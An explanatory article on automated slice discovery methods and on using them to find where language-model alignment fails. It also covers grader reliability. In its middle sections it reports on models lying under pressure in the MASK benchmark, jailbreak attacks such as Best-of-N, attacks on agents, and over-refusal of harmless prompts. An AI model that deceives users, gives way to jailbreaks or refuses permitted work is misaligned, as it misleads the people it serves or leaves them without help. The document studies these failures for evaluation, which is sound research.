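# Automated slice discovery for finding where model alignment breaks down

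## What slices are and how automated discovery works

Automated slice discovery methods find kinds of input on which a machine learning model does much worse than average. A slice is a subset of inputs that share some property, such as requests for medical advice from worried parents. The methods take a set of inputs, with a score for how well the model handled each one, and return groups worth examining. Engineers first used them on models that classify rows of a table, later on image and text classifiers, and more recently on language models.

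Suppose a developer tests a chat assistant on 10,000 requests and finds 200 unacceptable responses, a failure rate of 2%. In 300 of the requests, a parent asks what dose of a medicine to give a sick child, and the assistant fails on 60 of these, or 20%. It fails on 140 of the other 9,700, or about 1.4%. Dosage questions are therefore 3% of the requests but 30% of the failures, and the overall rate doesn't show this. If the assistant failed twice as often on dosage questions, the overall rate would rise only from 2% to 2.6%, and a slight worsening spread evenly over all requests could raise it by the same amount.

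Real data show the same pattern. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to predict from census records whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. They measured its log loss, which is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.693 for random guessing. The average over 30,000 people was 0.35, which looks acceptable. The loss was 0.22 for women, but 0.44 for people with a bachelor's degree, 0.49 for those with a master's and 0.56 for the 400 or so with a doctorate.

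### The condition for an error slice

An error slice is a slice on which the model fails clearly more often than it does overall. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, turn this into a condition on expected loss. In slightly simplified notation:

E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | S = 1] > E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] + ε

X is an input, Y is its correct answer, and f is the model, so f(X) is the model's output. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the output is; in the simplest version it is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if the example belongs to the slice and 0 if it does not, and the vertical bar means "given that". E is the expected value, the average over the whole population of inputs. ε (epsilon) is the margin by which the slice's average loss must exceed the overall average for the slice to count. When the loss is 0 or 1, the expected loss is the failure rate, so the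 dosage questions meet the condition for any ε below 0.18.

Choosing ε takes judgement, because a search at 0.01 will return a long list of mild weaknesses, while a search at 0.25 will miss the parents.

A slice can also be compared with either the overall average or the rest of the data. The overall average includes the slice itself, so a large slice with high loss raises the average and makes its own gap look smaller. Chung and colleagues instead compare each slice with its "counterpart", meaning all the remaining examples. If the slice makes up a share p of the data, its gap to the overall average is (1 − p) times its gap to the rest. The difference hardly matters for a slice with 3% of the data, but using the overall average halves the gap for a slice with half the data. In the census example, people in professional occupations had a higher loss than men (0.45 against 0.41), but men differed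 more from their counterpart, women, whose loss was 0.22.

A raw gap in loss also doesn't account for how much losses vary between examples. Chung and colleagues therefore divide the gap by a pooled measure of that spread to get an effect size. An effect size of 1.0 means the two groups differ by one standard deviation. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The dosage questions have an effect size of about 0.63.

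A high failure rate alone does not make a slice useful. A tester could gather the 200 failures from the invented example, call them a slice, and report a failure rate of 100%. That group would pass the test for nearly any ε but tell the developer nothing new, because it lacks coherence, the degree to which the members of a slice share one property that a person can recognise and state. Coherence is the more important part of the definition, but it is harder to measure than the failure rate. Yu and colleagues ask that a slice be as coherent as possible but set no minimum. They also point out that the field had no proper way to score coherence without slices that people had labelled beforehand.

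Chung and colleagues also prefer large slices. They note that a model might have a high loss on thirty-year-old German men, but that there may be too few of them to affect overall performance much. This preference makes sense when all errors are about equally harmful. It is poorly suited to safety, where a rare slice in which an assistant gives dangerous instructions can matter more than a common one in which it is unhelpful.

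### Slice Finder and the search over table columns

Chung and colleagues built Slice Finder, which works on tables. A slice is a combination of column values, such as "country = Germany and gender = male", so keeping slices coherent takes almost no extra work. Anyone can read such a description, and it is easier to read when it has fewer conditions.

The search starts with every slice defined by a single condition. The program computes each slice's effect size and keeps those that reach a threshold. It then runs a statistical test on these slices, largest first, to check that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Slices that pass go into the report, and the program does not divide them further, since a narrower version would be smaller and harder to read. The program adds one more condition to each slice that fails either check, then repeats the checks. The search stops once it has found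 as many slices as the user asked for or has run out of combinations. Because some slices will pass by chance when so many are tested, the program also keeps a running budget for false alarms.

Nobody knows the true weak slices in a real dataset, so Chung and colleagues planted some. They picked slices at random and flipped the correct labels of half their members, which guaranteed that the model would do badly there. The step-by-step search recovered these slices more accurately than a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data into separate branches. A tree puts each example in exactly one branch, so its slices cannot overlap. Both methods did much better than clustering, which groups similar examples without regard to column values. The clusters' effect sizes averaged around zero, which shows that similar examples aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

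In *FreaAI*, Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici (2021) at IBM also searched tables, using decision trees over one to three columns at a time. On one dataset, their classifier was right about 85% of the time overall, but only about 67% of the time for people in one employment category who worked 40 to 43 hours a week. They also tried several clustering algorithms with varied settings and report that these found weak groups, but they could not automatically identify which columns were responsible. The two teams therefore disagree about whether clustering finds weak groups and agree that people struggle to interpret the results. Work on text has the same interpretation problem.

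### Inputs without columns

Photographs and chat messages have no columns to search, though they may carry some metadata, such as a date or a language. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that metadata helps only if somebody thought of the right category and recorded it. Chat logs have no column for "worried parent", for example.

Later methods build a substitute for metadata. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) traces their development from Slice Finder and SliceLine, a faster search over column combinations, to methods such as Domino and Spotlight, which work on learned representations of the data. Domino, for example, clusters failures. Others, such as LADDER and HiBug2, use language or generated attributes to propose what the failures have in common. Some tools still search metadata where it exists. *CASPER* (2026), which uses slices to decide what to retest in systems built on language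 models, describes one such tool, SliceTeller. SliceTeller's exhaustive search can return so many slices that its designers had to add a step to remove redundant ones.

For a language model, slice discovery often begins with a single odd answer. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. They wondered whether the model tends to treat cold places as northern. It also wrongly answered that a person moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Two errors only hint at a slice, and this one concerns geography, not safety, but the process for investigating a suspected slice is the same for both.

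It has six steps:

1. Label the failures. Someone, or some program, marks which of the 10,000 responses were unacceptable.
2. Represent the inputs. Usually each request becomes an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together.
3. Group them, so that the dosage questions end up in one place.
4. Describe the group in words: "parents asking about doses for children".
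5. Look for new examples that fit the description, either by writing fresh prompts or by searching real conversations.
6. Test whether the model fails more often on examples that played no part in the search.

With tabular data, the second, third and fourth steps are nearly one step, because the same column values represent each example, define the group and describe it. With text, these steps are separate, and each can fail on its own. For example, a group's examples can be close together in the embedding but share no property that a person could name, or a fluent description can fit only half the group.

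The embedding in the second step can come from a separate, general-purpose model or from the internal activity of the model under test. *CB-SLICE* (2026) argues for using the tested model's internal activity, on the ground that an explanation should rest on what that model has learned. This method requires training a special kind of model built around concepts that people can name, which takes extra computation.

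The inputs should also be ones the model did not train on. Yu and colleagues explain that a deep network usually fits its training data almost perfectly, so its few mistakes there are of little use for predicting how it will do on other data.

### When the loss is an alignment failure

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers, where every input has a right answer and the loss compares the model's output with that answer. Alignment failures include harmful compliance (helping with a request the model should decline), needless refusal (declining a harmless request), deception, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A question from a frightened parent, for example, has no single correct response, so a grader (a rule, a person or another model) has to decide whether the model's response was acceptable.

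In the formal condition, the comparison ℓ(f(X), Y) gives way to a judgement L(X, R), where R is the response the model happened to produce:

E[L(X, R) | S = 1] > E[L(X, R)] + ε

The form is the same, but the loss is now only as accurate as the grader. A grader that is harsh on one topic will produce an error slice there even if the model does no worse on that topic.

A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. With only one response per prompt, a failure rate of 20% on dosage questions could mean that a fifth of the questions always go wrong, or that every question goes wrong a fifth of the time. In the first case there is probably a narrower slice inside the one already found, while in the second there may be nothing further to find.

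The third change is to compute the baseline average only over requests where the failure could happen. Harmful compliance, for example, can occur only on harmful requests. If 1,000 of 10,000 test requests are harmful and the model complies with 50 of them, its rate of harmful compliance is 0.5% overall but 5% among harmful requests. A search over all 10,000 would then find that harmful compliance is concentrated in harmful requests, which is already true by definition.

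For the same reason, it is unwise to combine different failures into one score. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of language models, found essentially no relationship between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it complies with harmful ones. Airavata, a 2024 model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B, from the same year, refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones. These figures compare whole models, but if slices within one model behave similarly, a search on the combined score could merge two unrelated weaknesses or let one mask the other.

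### The model and the classifier that watches it

Many AI products pair the main model with a safety classifier, a second model that reads the request, the response or both and flags what looks harmful. The classifier can have its own error slices, which are distinct from those of the main model. For example, a classifier may miss insults aimed at one religious group, whether or not the main model would ever write them.

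Zhang and colleagues' experiments concern classifiers. They used online comments that people had already marked for toxicity and sorted into slices, along with internal representations from Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024). Their method repeatedly picks a comment whose membership in a slice is uncertain, and an annotator decides whether it belongs. For a slice called "disagree", based on reactions to comments, the method reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labelled comments out of 12,504. Identity slices, such as "female" or "Christian", were easier than some reaction-based ones, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to similar wording among their members. The result suggests that a small amount of human labelling can identify a slice's members fairly accurately once someone has the slice in mind. It is weaker evidence about finding slices that no one has thought of, and it does not bear directly on how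 a model behaves in conversation.

The two kinds of weakness matter most where they overlap. Suppose the assistant gives a harmful answer to 20% of dosage questions, and the classifier misses 10% of harmful answers in general but 50% of those about medicines for children. A developer who used the classifier's average miss rate would expect 2% of dosage questions to end in a harmful answer that reaches the parent, but the true figure would be 10%.

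### Reasons to expect uneven alignment

Slice discovery is useful only if alignment failures cluster. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team, gives some reason to think they do. It reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of the company's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, there will be other contexts where the training had little effect. The report is a developer's summary of experience and does not identify those contexts.

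The audit in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found an imbalance between kinds of harm across models from several developers. It suggests that safety training data may have concentrated on the harms that get the most public attention and included too few examples of others, such as language that targets disabled people.

Some evidence suggests, however, that alignment training can carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, and in longer test conversations. But a benchmark score is also an average. If the overall failure rate falls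 from 10% to 3%, the model could still fail 20% of the time on a group that makes up 5% of the prompts.

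## Deciding which responses count as failures

A slice discovery method can only group failures that a human or automated grader has already labelled. If the grader never marks flattery as a failure, the method will not return a slice of flattering answers, however common they are.

Exact checks give the most reliable labels where they apply. A program can compare an answer with a known one, run the code a model wrote, or look up whether an agent deleted a file. Such checks suit capability tests but cover little of safety or honesty. People can judge almost anything, but they are slow, and their labels depend on the question they are asked. Users of Chatbot Arena, for example, vote for whichever of two anonymous answers they prefer, and people can prefer an answer that is false or unsafe. Safety classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, sort text into harmful and harmless at little cost. An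 LLM grader works from written instructions, so a developer can change the definition of failure by editing them. It can also give a score, as in Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying real conversations, which rates how concerning a conversation is.

### A lie needs two answers

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, with the intent that someone accept the statement as true. "Belief" here means the answer the model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something else, so the test doesn't depend on whether language models believe things in the way people do.

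MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). People wrote a "pressure prompt" for each one, a realistic situation that gives the model a reason to state something false. The test then has four steps:

1. The model responds to the pressure prompt.
2. In a separate conversation, it answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two related questions, which should fit with the first answer if the belief is stable.
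3. An LLM grader records which version of the proposition each response asserts, if any. A phrase like "some people say" doesn't count as an assertion.
4. A program compares S with B to measure honesty, and B with the truth to measure accuracy.

Ren and colleagues found that asking a grader directly whether the two answers matched was unreliable, so the grader only extracts claims. They checked the process by hand on 150 examples and agreed with its final label 86.4% of the time.

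| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and true | The same | Honest, accurate |
| Consistent and true | False | Lie |
| Consistent and false | The same | Honest, inaccurate |
| Consistent and false | True | Lie, although the statement is true |
| Consistent | Commits to nothing | Evasion |
| Inconsistent | Anything | No belief, so no lie |

Some examples skip the neutral questions, because the pressure prompt itself gives the model the facts.

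Among the leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the smallest share of examples (26.6%) and Grok 2 in the largest (63.0%). Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. In October 2026, models on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 private examples, avoided lying in 42% to 96% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored 95% with extended reasoning on. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent 2026 re-run, reports that most of the seven newer models tested still fit the old trend, while two are much more honest than expected for their size.

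These scores count everything except a lie as honest, including evasions and cases with no stable belief, which Scale Labs puts at roughly 25% to 35% of responses. In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a commenter proposed a score that ignores evasions. One of the benchmark's makers replied that a model that always evades should count as lying 0% of the time, since it never states a falsehood. That rule is reasonable for ranking models, but for slice discovery it is safer to label lies, evasions and missing beliefs separately. Otherwise, a topic on which the model has no stable beliefs would look like one on which it is unusually honest.

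A reader of the Center for AI Safety's *Superintelligence Strategy* newsletter also questioned whether MASK measures deception at all, objecting that more capable models may just be better at taking on whatever role a prompt implies. Ren and colleagues excluded obvious role-play and fiction. They also asked GPT-4o a follow-up question that removed the pressure, and its account of whether it had lied matched their label in 83.6% of cases. I don't think that settles the question of intent, which the benchmark builds into its scenarios and does not check separately.

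A discovered slice such as "prompts that cast the model as a press officer" could reflect obedience to instructions as much as a tendency to deceive.

### Ignorance and dishonesty

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Under the MASK rules none of these answers was a lie, because the model had no stable belief for them to contradict.

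Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses partly to rare facts. They derive that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after its initial training. They also argue that later tests reward guessing, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Slices where the model is ignorant should therefore tend to follow how obscure the subject is, while slices where it is dishonest should depend more on what it stands to gain by a false answer.

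*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) separates lies from honest mistakes by comparing how often a model is wrong on a neutral question with how often it is wrong when it has an incentive to lie. Suppose a model under pressure makes false statements 45% of the time, both about minor scientists' birthdays and about the faults of a product it is selling. On neutral questions, it is wrong about the birthdays 43% of the time and about the product 3% of the time. A label that marks only false statements would make the two slices look equally bad, even though pressure raises the error rate by 2 points for the birthdays and 42 for the product. The developer needs to teach the model to admit uncertainty about the birthdays and to resist sales pressure when describing the product.

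This subtraction works for groups of questions but doesn't show which individual statements were lies. MASK labels each example, so it is more useful as input to a search.

### Two safety labels

Harmful compliance and needless refusal need separate labels because a model's rate of harmful compliance is a weak indicator of its rate of needless refusal. An assistant that refused every question about medicines would never comply harmfully on that topic, but it would be useless to a worried parent. To tell a needless refusal from a correct one, the grader has to judge the request as well as the response.

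Many responses fall between refusal and compliance. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 responses as safe, partial or harmful, then settled their disagreements. Only 132 were clearly safe or harmful, though the sample deliberately included many disputed cases. On those 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times and Llama Guard 102 times. A search that counts partial answers as failures may return a slice of heavily hedged answers, but one that excludes them may miss a topic on which the model regularly reveals part of something dangerous.

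### Several responses to each prompt

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, at four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one of the labels "refuse", "partial" and "comply". For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the label from many samples 92.5% of the time, ranging from 98.7% at temperature zero to 90.3% at the highest temperature.

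Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. A search that used one response per prompt would find a different set of copyright failures each time it ran.

If a model fails on a prompt with probability p, the failure rate measured from n independent responses has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a prompt that fails 20% of the time, a single response will look fine 80% of the time. Ten responses will all look fine only about 11% of the time, but the standard error is still 13 percentage points. Ten responses are enough to catch most such prompts, but not to rank them precisely. To estimate the rate for a whole slice, adding new prompts usually helps more than drawing more responses from the same ones, because repeated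 responses can't reduce the error that comes from variation between prompts.

The developer also has to decide how to combine several responses to the same prompt. Ren and colleagues tried a strict rule that counts an example as a lie if the model lies in any of ten attempts. GPT-4o's lying rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%. The rule makes sense if one lie in ten is unacceptable, but it makes false alarms more likely. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of responses and its errors are independent, there is about an 18% chance that it will flag at least one of ten responses that contain no lie.

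*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in tests of Best-of-N, an attack that tries many variations of a prompt and keeps the output most likely to count as harmful. Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack in one comparison, but it was the least successful after a correction for false alarms.

### How often LLM graders are wrong

Some recent LLM graders do about as well as people. *Is it my preference?* (2026) compared LLM labels with human labels on 200 attribution questions and 35 security reviews, after a third person settled the annotators' disagreements. The LLM labels matched the settled labels 88% to 90% of the time, while two annotators agreed 88.5% to 92% of the time.

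When failures are rare, a grader can agree with human labels on most items and still miss the failures. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a 54-item pilot in which a small LLM grader agreed with the human label on safety risk 72.2% of the time. A grader that always answered "no risk" would have agreed 79.6% of the time. The LLM grader found none of the 11 risky items. One person wrote and labeled the items, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but slice discovery depends on the rare label that this grader missed.

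In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), experts checked 270 responses and agreed with the grader on 86.7% of them. The grader missed 26 violations, which involved subtle harms, and raised about 10 false alarms. The published 9.6% rate of missed violations is a share of all 270 responses. The other published figures imply about 194 real violations, of which the grader missed about 13%.

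The worst results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which used 6,642 human labels to test four safety graders on responses to adversarial prompts. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, the graders' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. It also varied with the attack, the topic and the model that wrote the response. A different grader had already flagged all the responses, which removed the easy refusals, so the four graders would do better on ordinary traffic. But a search for error slices also works from flagged responses, so this is a relevant test of false alarms.

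Style accounts for some of these errors. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as lists, news reports and stories. People gave the stories the same labels as the originals, but the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful stories, up from 12%. WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 12%, and ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70%. Llama Guard missed no more than before but raised more false alarms. With only 50 harmful responses, each one changes the miss rate by 2 percentage points, so the smaller changes are uncertain.

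Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 general-purpose models from 2023 and 2024 as graders. When choosing the safer of two responses, the models agreed with people 62% to 71% of the time. When a response was paired with a copy that differed only by an opening apology, most graders favoured the apologetic copy, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. Real refusals often begin with an apology, so a grader can learn to treat the apology itself as a sign of safety. Adding fake citations made several graders less likely to favour a response. These models are now old, but the better agreement in *Is it my preference?* comes from a different task, so it doesn't show that newer graders are free of the problem.

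### A slice that describes the grader

Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses and all of them are safe. Of these, 100 are in a style that the grader often misjudges, such as a story in which a villain explains his plans. The grader wrongly flags 30% of those 100 as failures and 2% of the other 900. The result is 30 false alarms in that style and 18 elsewhere, for an apparent failure rate of 4.8%.

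A discovery method will find that 10% of the responses contain 62.5% of the failures. If the model writes this way mainly when users ask for crime fiction, the slice will appear as a coherent group that a person can easily describe as "requests for crime stories". Its failure rate is 25 points above the average, and its effect size is about 0.83, higher than the 0.63 of the dosage questions in the earlier example, where the failures were real. This slice is a real pattern in the grader's errors, and the model has done nothing wrong, but fresh crime-story requests will still confirm the result as long as the same grader labels them.

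The general relation is:

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a

Here q is the rate at which the grader flags responses in a group, p is the true failure rate, m is the share of failures the grader misses, and a is the share of acceptable responses it wrongly flags. A group's q can be high because either p or a is high. In the crime-story example, p is zero, so q equals a.

Misses can hide a real slice in the same way. Suppose a model fails on 20% of requests for stories and 15% of other requests, and the grader has the miss rates that Eiras and colleagues measured for the HarmBench classifier, 36% on stories and 12% on the original responses. Ignoring false alarms, the grader will flag 12.8% of the stories and 13.2% of the rest, so the flag rates will not lead the search to return the stories.

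### Checking the labels

A second grader helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the crime-story example, a second grader with an independent 2% false alarm rate would confirm fewer than one of the 30 flags. But if it shared the first grader's bias against the style and confirmed half the flags, 15 false alarms would remain in the slice and almost none outside it, so the false slice would look even more distinct than before.

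Graders share mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a grader's accuracy typically fell from a little over 50% to between 17% and 30% on responses that all the other graders had labelled wrongly. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got better results from a panel of three models, chosen partly for their opposing biases, but apologies and the order of the responses still affected its judgments. Disagreement between graders is at least a useful warning. When Larsen replaced one grader with another on the same Llama responses, the share of prompts whose labels varied fell from 32% to 27.3%.

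People can estimate m and a directly if they read responses both inside and outside the suspected slice. Without seeing the grader's labels, they should read flagged responses to find false alarms and unflagged ones to find misses. In the crime-story example, a reader of the 30 flagged stories would find no failures, which is enough to reject the slice. Misses take more work to find because most unflagged responses are fine. Another useful check is to rewrite some of the slice's responses in a plain style, the reverse of what Eiras and colleagues did, and grade them again. If the meaning stays the same and the flags disappear, the grader was reacting to the style.

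Agents act through software, so a label can be based on what happened during the run. *SynChain* (2026) used an LLM grader to decide from execution evidence whether an attack on an agent had succeeded. People who couldn't see the grader's verdicts checked 100 runs, using the task, the log, the final response and the files the agent produced. They agreed with the grader on 96, and in the other four it had counted a failed attack as a success. Logs can show whether an agent sent a message or deleted a file, but not whether its advice to a parent was acceptable.

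## Clustering failures by similarity

Once the responses have failure labels, a developer can look for what the failures have in common. The simplest approach, grouping only the failures by similarity, mostly shows what users ask about. If 30% of requests concern programming and the assistant fails equally often on every topic, about 30% of the failures will concern programming too. A useful method therefore has to group successes and failures together, so that it can find groups where failures are unusually common.

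Most methods for clustering failures by similarity come from work on image classifiers. They need only an embedding and a score for each item, so they can also work on requests to a chat assistant, but nearly all the evidence on how well they perform comes from classifiers.

### How Domino forms its clusters

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that many later studies use for comparison. The method embeds the inputs, divides them into clusters, and describes each cluster.

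For photographs, the embedding comes from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP places both in the same space, so a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog".

The second step fits a mixture model, which assumes that each item belongs to one of several hidden clusters. Each cluster has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu and colleagues apply the method to a classifier that detects cars. One cluster contains photographs taken inside cars. The correct label is "car", but the classifier often predicts something else, and this mismatch makes the cluster a candidate error slice.

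The fitting procedure looks for the clusters that make the data most probable, by maximising this log-likelihood:

ℓ(φ) = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

The outer sum runs over the items and the inner sum over the clusters. P(Sⱼ) is the share of items in cluster j. The other three terms give the probability, within that cluster, of the item's embedding zᵢ, its correct label yᵢ and the model's prediction ŷᵢ. φ stands for all the cluster parameters. The exponent γ sets how much the label and prediction count relative to the embedding.

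The program alternates between estimating how likely each item is to belong to each cluster and using those estimates to update the clusters' typical embeddings, labels and predictions. It starts from clusters in which nearly all items share the same label and prediction, which helps keep false alarms separate from misses. Eyuboglu and colleagues fit 25 clusters and return the ones with the largest gap between labels and predictions.

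They also considered a simpler design, which adds each item's loss to its embedding as one more number and then runs ordinary clustering. This design often failed to find the weak groups, probably because one number has little influence among hundreds.

In the last step, Domino averages the embeddings in a cluster and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the result.

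A chat assistant has no correct label and prediction to compare, so the natural adaptation is to replace the label and prediction terms with a single term, P(Lᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ, where Lᵢ is the failure label.

### How much the failures should count

The effect of γ is easiest to see with one item. Suppose an assistant fails on a request, and the embedding, together with the sizes of the clusters, favours cluster A over cluster B by 2 to 1. The assistant fails on 10% of the requests in A and 80% of those in B. The probability that the request belongs to A is:

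P(A) = (2 × 0.1^γ) / (2 × 0.1^γ + 1 × 0.8^γ)

When γ is 0, the failure has no influence and the probability is 67%. When γ is 1, the probability falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 20%, so the request probably belongs to B. If the assistant had succeeded on the same request, the success rates of 90% and 20% would replace the failure rates, and the probability would rise instead.

| γ | Probability of A if the assistant failed | Probability of A if it succeeded |
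|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 81% |
| 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | 3% | 98% |

With a higher γ, two nearly identical requests can end up in different clusters only because the model failed on one of them. The method moves failures into a cluster and successes out of it, so that cluster has a higher failure rate than new requests of the same kind would. A cluster's failure rate on the data used to form it is therefore a poor estimate of how weak the model is on such requests.

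Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 in their experiments. In the example, that would multiply the odds in favour of B by 8¹⁰, or about a billion. The embedding can still outweigh this, because their embeddings had up to 128 dimensions after compression and each dimension contributes its own factor to the odds. With 128 dimensions, A would need to fit the request just 18% better than B on each one to cancel out the billion. The right γ depends on the number of dimensions, so a value that works for one embedding may be far too strong for another. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ when the clusters look incoherent and raising it when the model does well on them.

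### What Domino recovered

To measure how often Domino works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings, each with a dataset, a classifier trained on it and at least one known weak slice. Of these, 984 used ordinary photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity.

The Domino paper produced weak slices in three ways. It made one kind of example rare in the training data, mislabelled a share of one kind, or created a misleading correlation. For one such correlation, it selected photographs of celebrities so that people with eyeglasses usually wore neckties too, then trained a classifier to detect neckties. The classifier correctly recognised the absence of a tie 99.1% of the time overall, but only 51.9% of the time for people wearing glasses. Domino found this slice, and the ten photographs it ranked highest in one cluster all showed someone with glasses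 and no tie.

Across all settings, Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Some of the misses may be less serious than they look, because a trained classifier can have other real weaknesses that nobody planted, and Domino may have found those. According to the paper's introduction, Domino also sometimes returns clusters whose members seem to have nothing in common.

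A much simpler method did better than the mixture model on the misleading correlations in photographs. It sorted the items by correct label and prediction, so all the false alarms formed one group and all the misses another. In the necktie example, the false alarms would be mostly people with glasses, and anyone looking through them would notice. Clustering is more useful when failures have several causes.

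Domino's results on text are weaker. In 2023, *Discover, Explain, Improve* by Hua, Jin and colleagues compared it with Edisa, a similar method they designed for text. Edisa also considers how far the classifier's confidence was from the correct answer, so it treats a confident mistake differently from a near miss. They fitted both methods to nine text datasets and used them to predict which new items a classifier would get wrong. For the language model BERT, 63% of the items Edisa picked were real mistakes, against 51% for Domino. Picking the items on which BERT was least confident also gave 51%, and picking at random gave 31%. But both methods beat the confidence baseline on the three datasets of toxic comments. Hua and colleagues tuned the settings on only one of the nine datasets, so Domino might do better with more tuning. BERT dates from 2018, and these results concern classification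 errors, most of them unrelated to safety.

### Searching for a dense region of failures

Domino divides all the data into clusters and then looks for bad ones. Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, introduced a year earlier, searches directly for one region where the loss is high. It places a ball in the embedding space and moves and resizes it to solve this problem:

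maximise Σᵢ kᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ, subject to Σᵢ kᵢ ≥ S, where kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

Here xᵢ is an item's embedding and ℓᵢ is its loss. The ball's centre is μ (mu), and τ (tau) sets how tightly the ball is focused. An item's weight kᵢ is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge, so the first expression is the average loss inside the ball. Without the minimum size S, the ball would shrink until it contained only the worst item. After finding one region, the program reduces the losses of the items in it and searches again.

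d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the data for images and 5% for other inputs, because smaller regions looked too selective to show a pattern and larger ones too mixed. This choice limits what the method can find. In a set of 10,000 requests, 2% is 200. If the assistant fails on 80% of a group of 30 requests and on 2% of the requests around it, a region of 200 that includes the whole group will have a failure rate of about 14%.

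In a test on Amazon reviews, the first region Spotlight found consisted of Spanish reviews, which a sentiment classifier trained on English consistently rated as negative. The individual reviews with the highest loss were mostly mislabelled, such as a four- or five-star review that complained about a CD. Grouping can help with scattered labelling errors because a few wrong labels have little effect on a region's average. It doesn't help when a grader makes the same mistake throughout a region.

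The results were less clear on a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Spotlight picked out the two topics with the highest loss but little other structure. The model produced one vector for each piece of the text, and d'Eon and colleagues were unsure which to use to represent the whole example. A developer who wants to embed a long conversation has the same problem.

### Clustering on a flat map

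In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue that clustering is easier in fewer dimensions. Their method, PlaneSpot, compresses the tested model's representation of each image into two numbers. It adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third number, then clusters the images by fitting a mixture model to all three. It ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster with 60 errors and an error rate of 20% scores 12, while one with 10 errors and a rate of 50% scores 5. This gives more weight to common problems, so a developer looking for rare but dangerous failures would need to change the ranking rule.

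To test PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues generated images of simple shapes and trained classifiers to fail on specific combinations, such as a square together with a circle. Because they controlled every property of the images, they knew all of each classifier's weak slices. PlaneSpot found 88% of them on average. On real photographs it found 48%, even though the team relaxed the standard for success.

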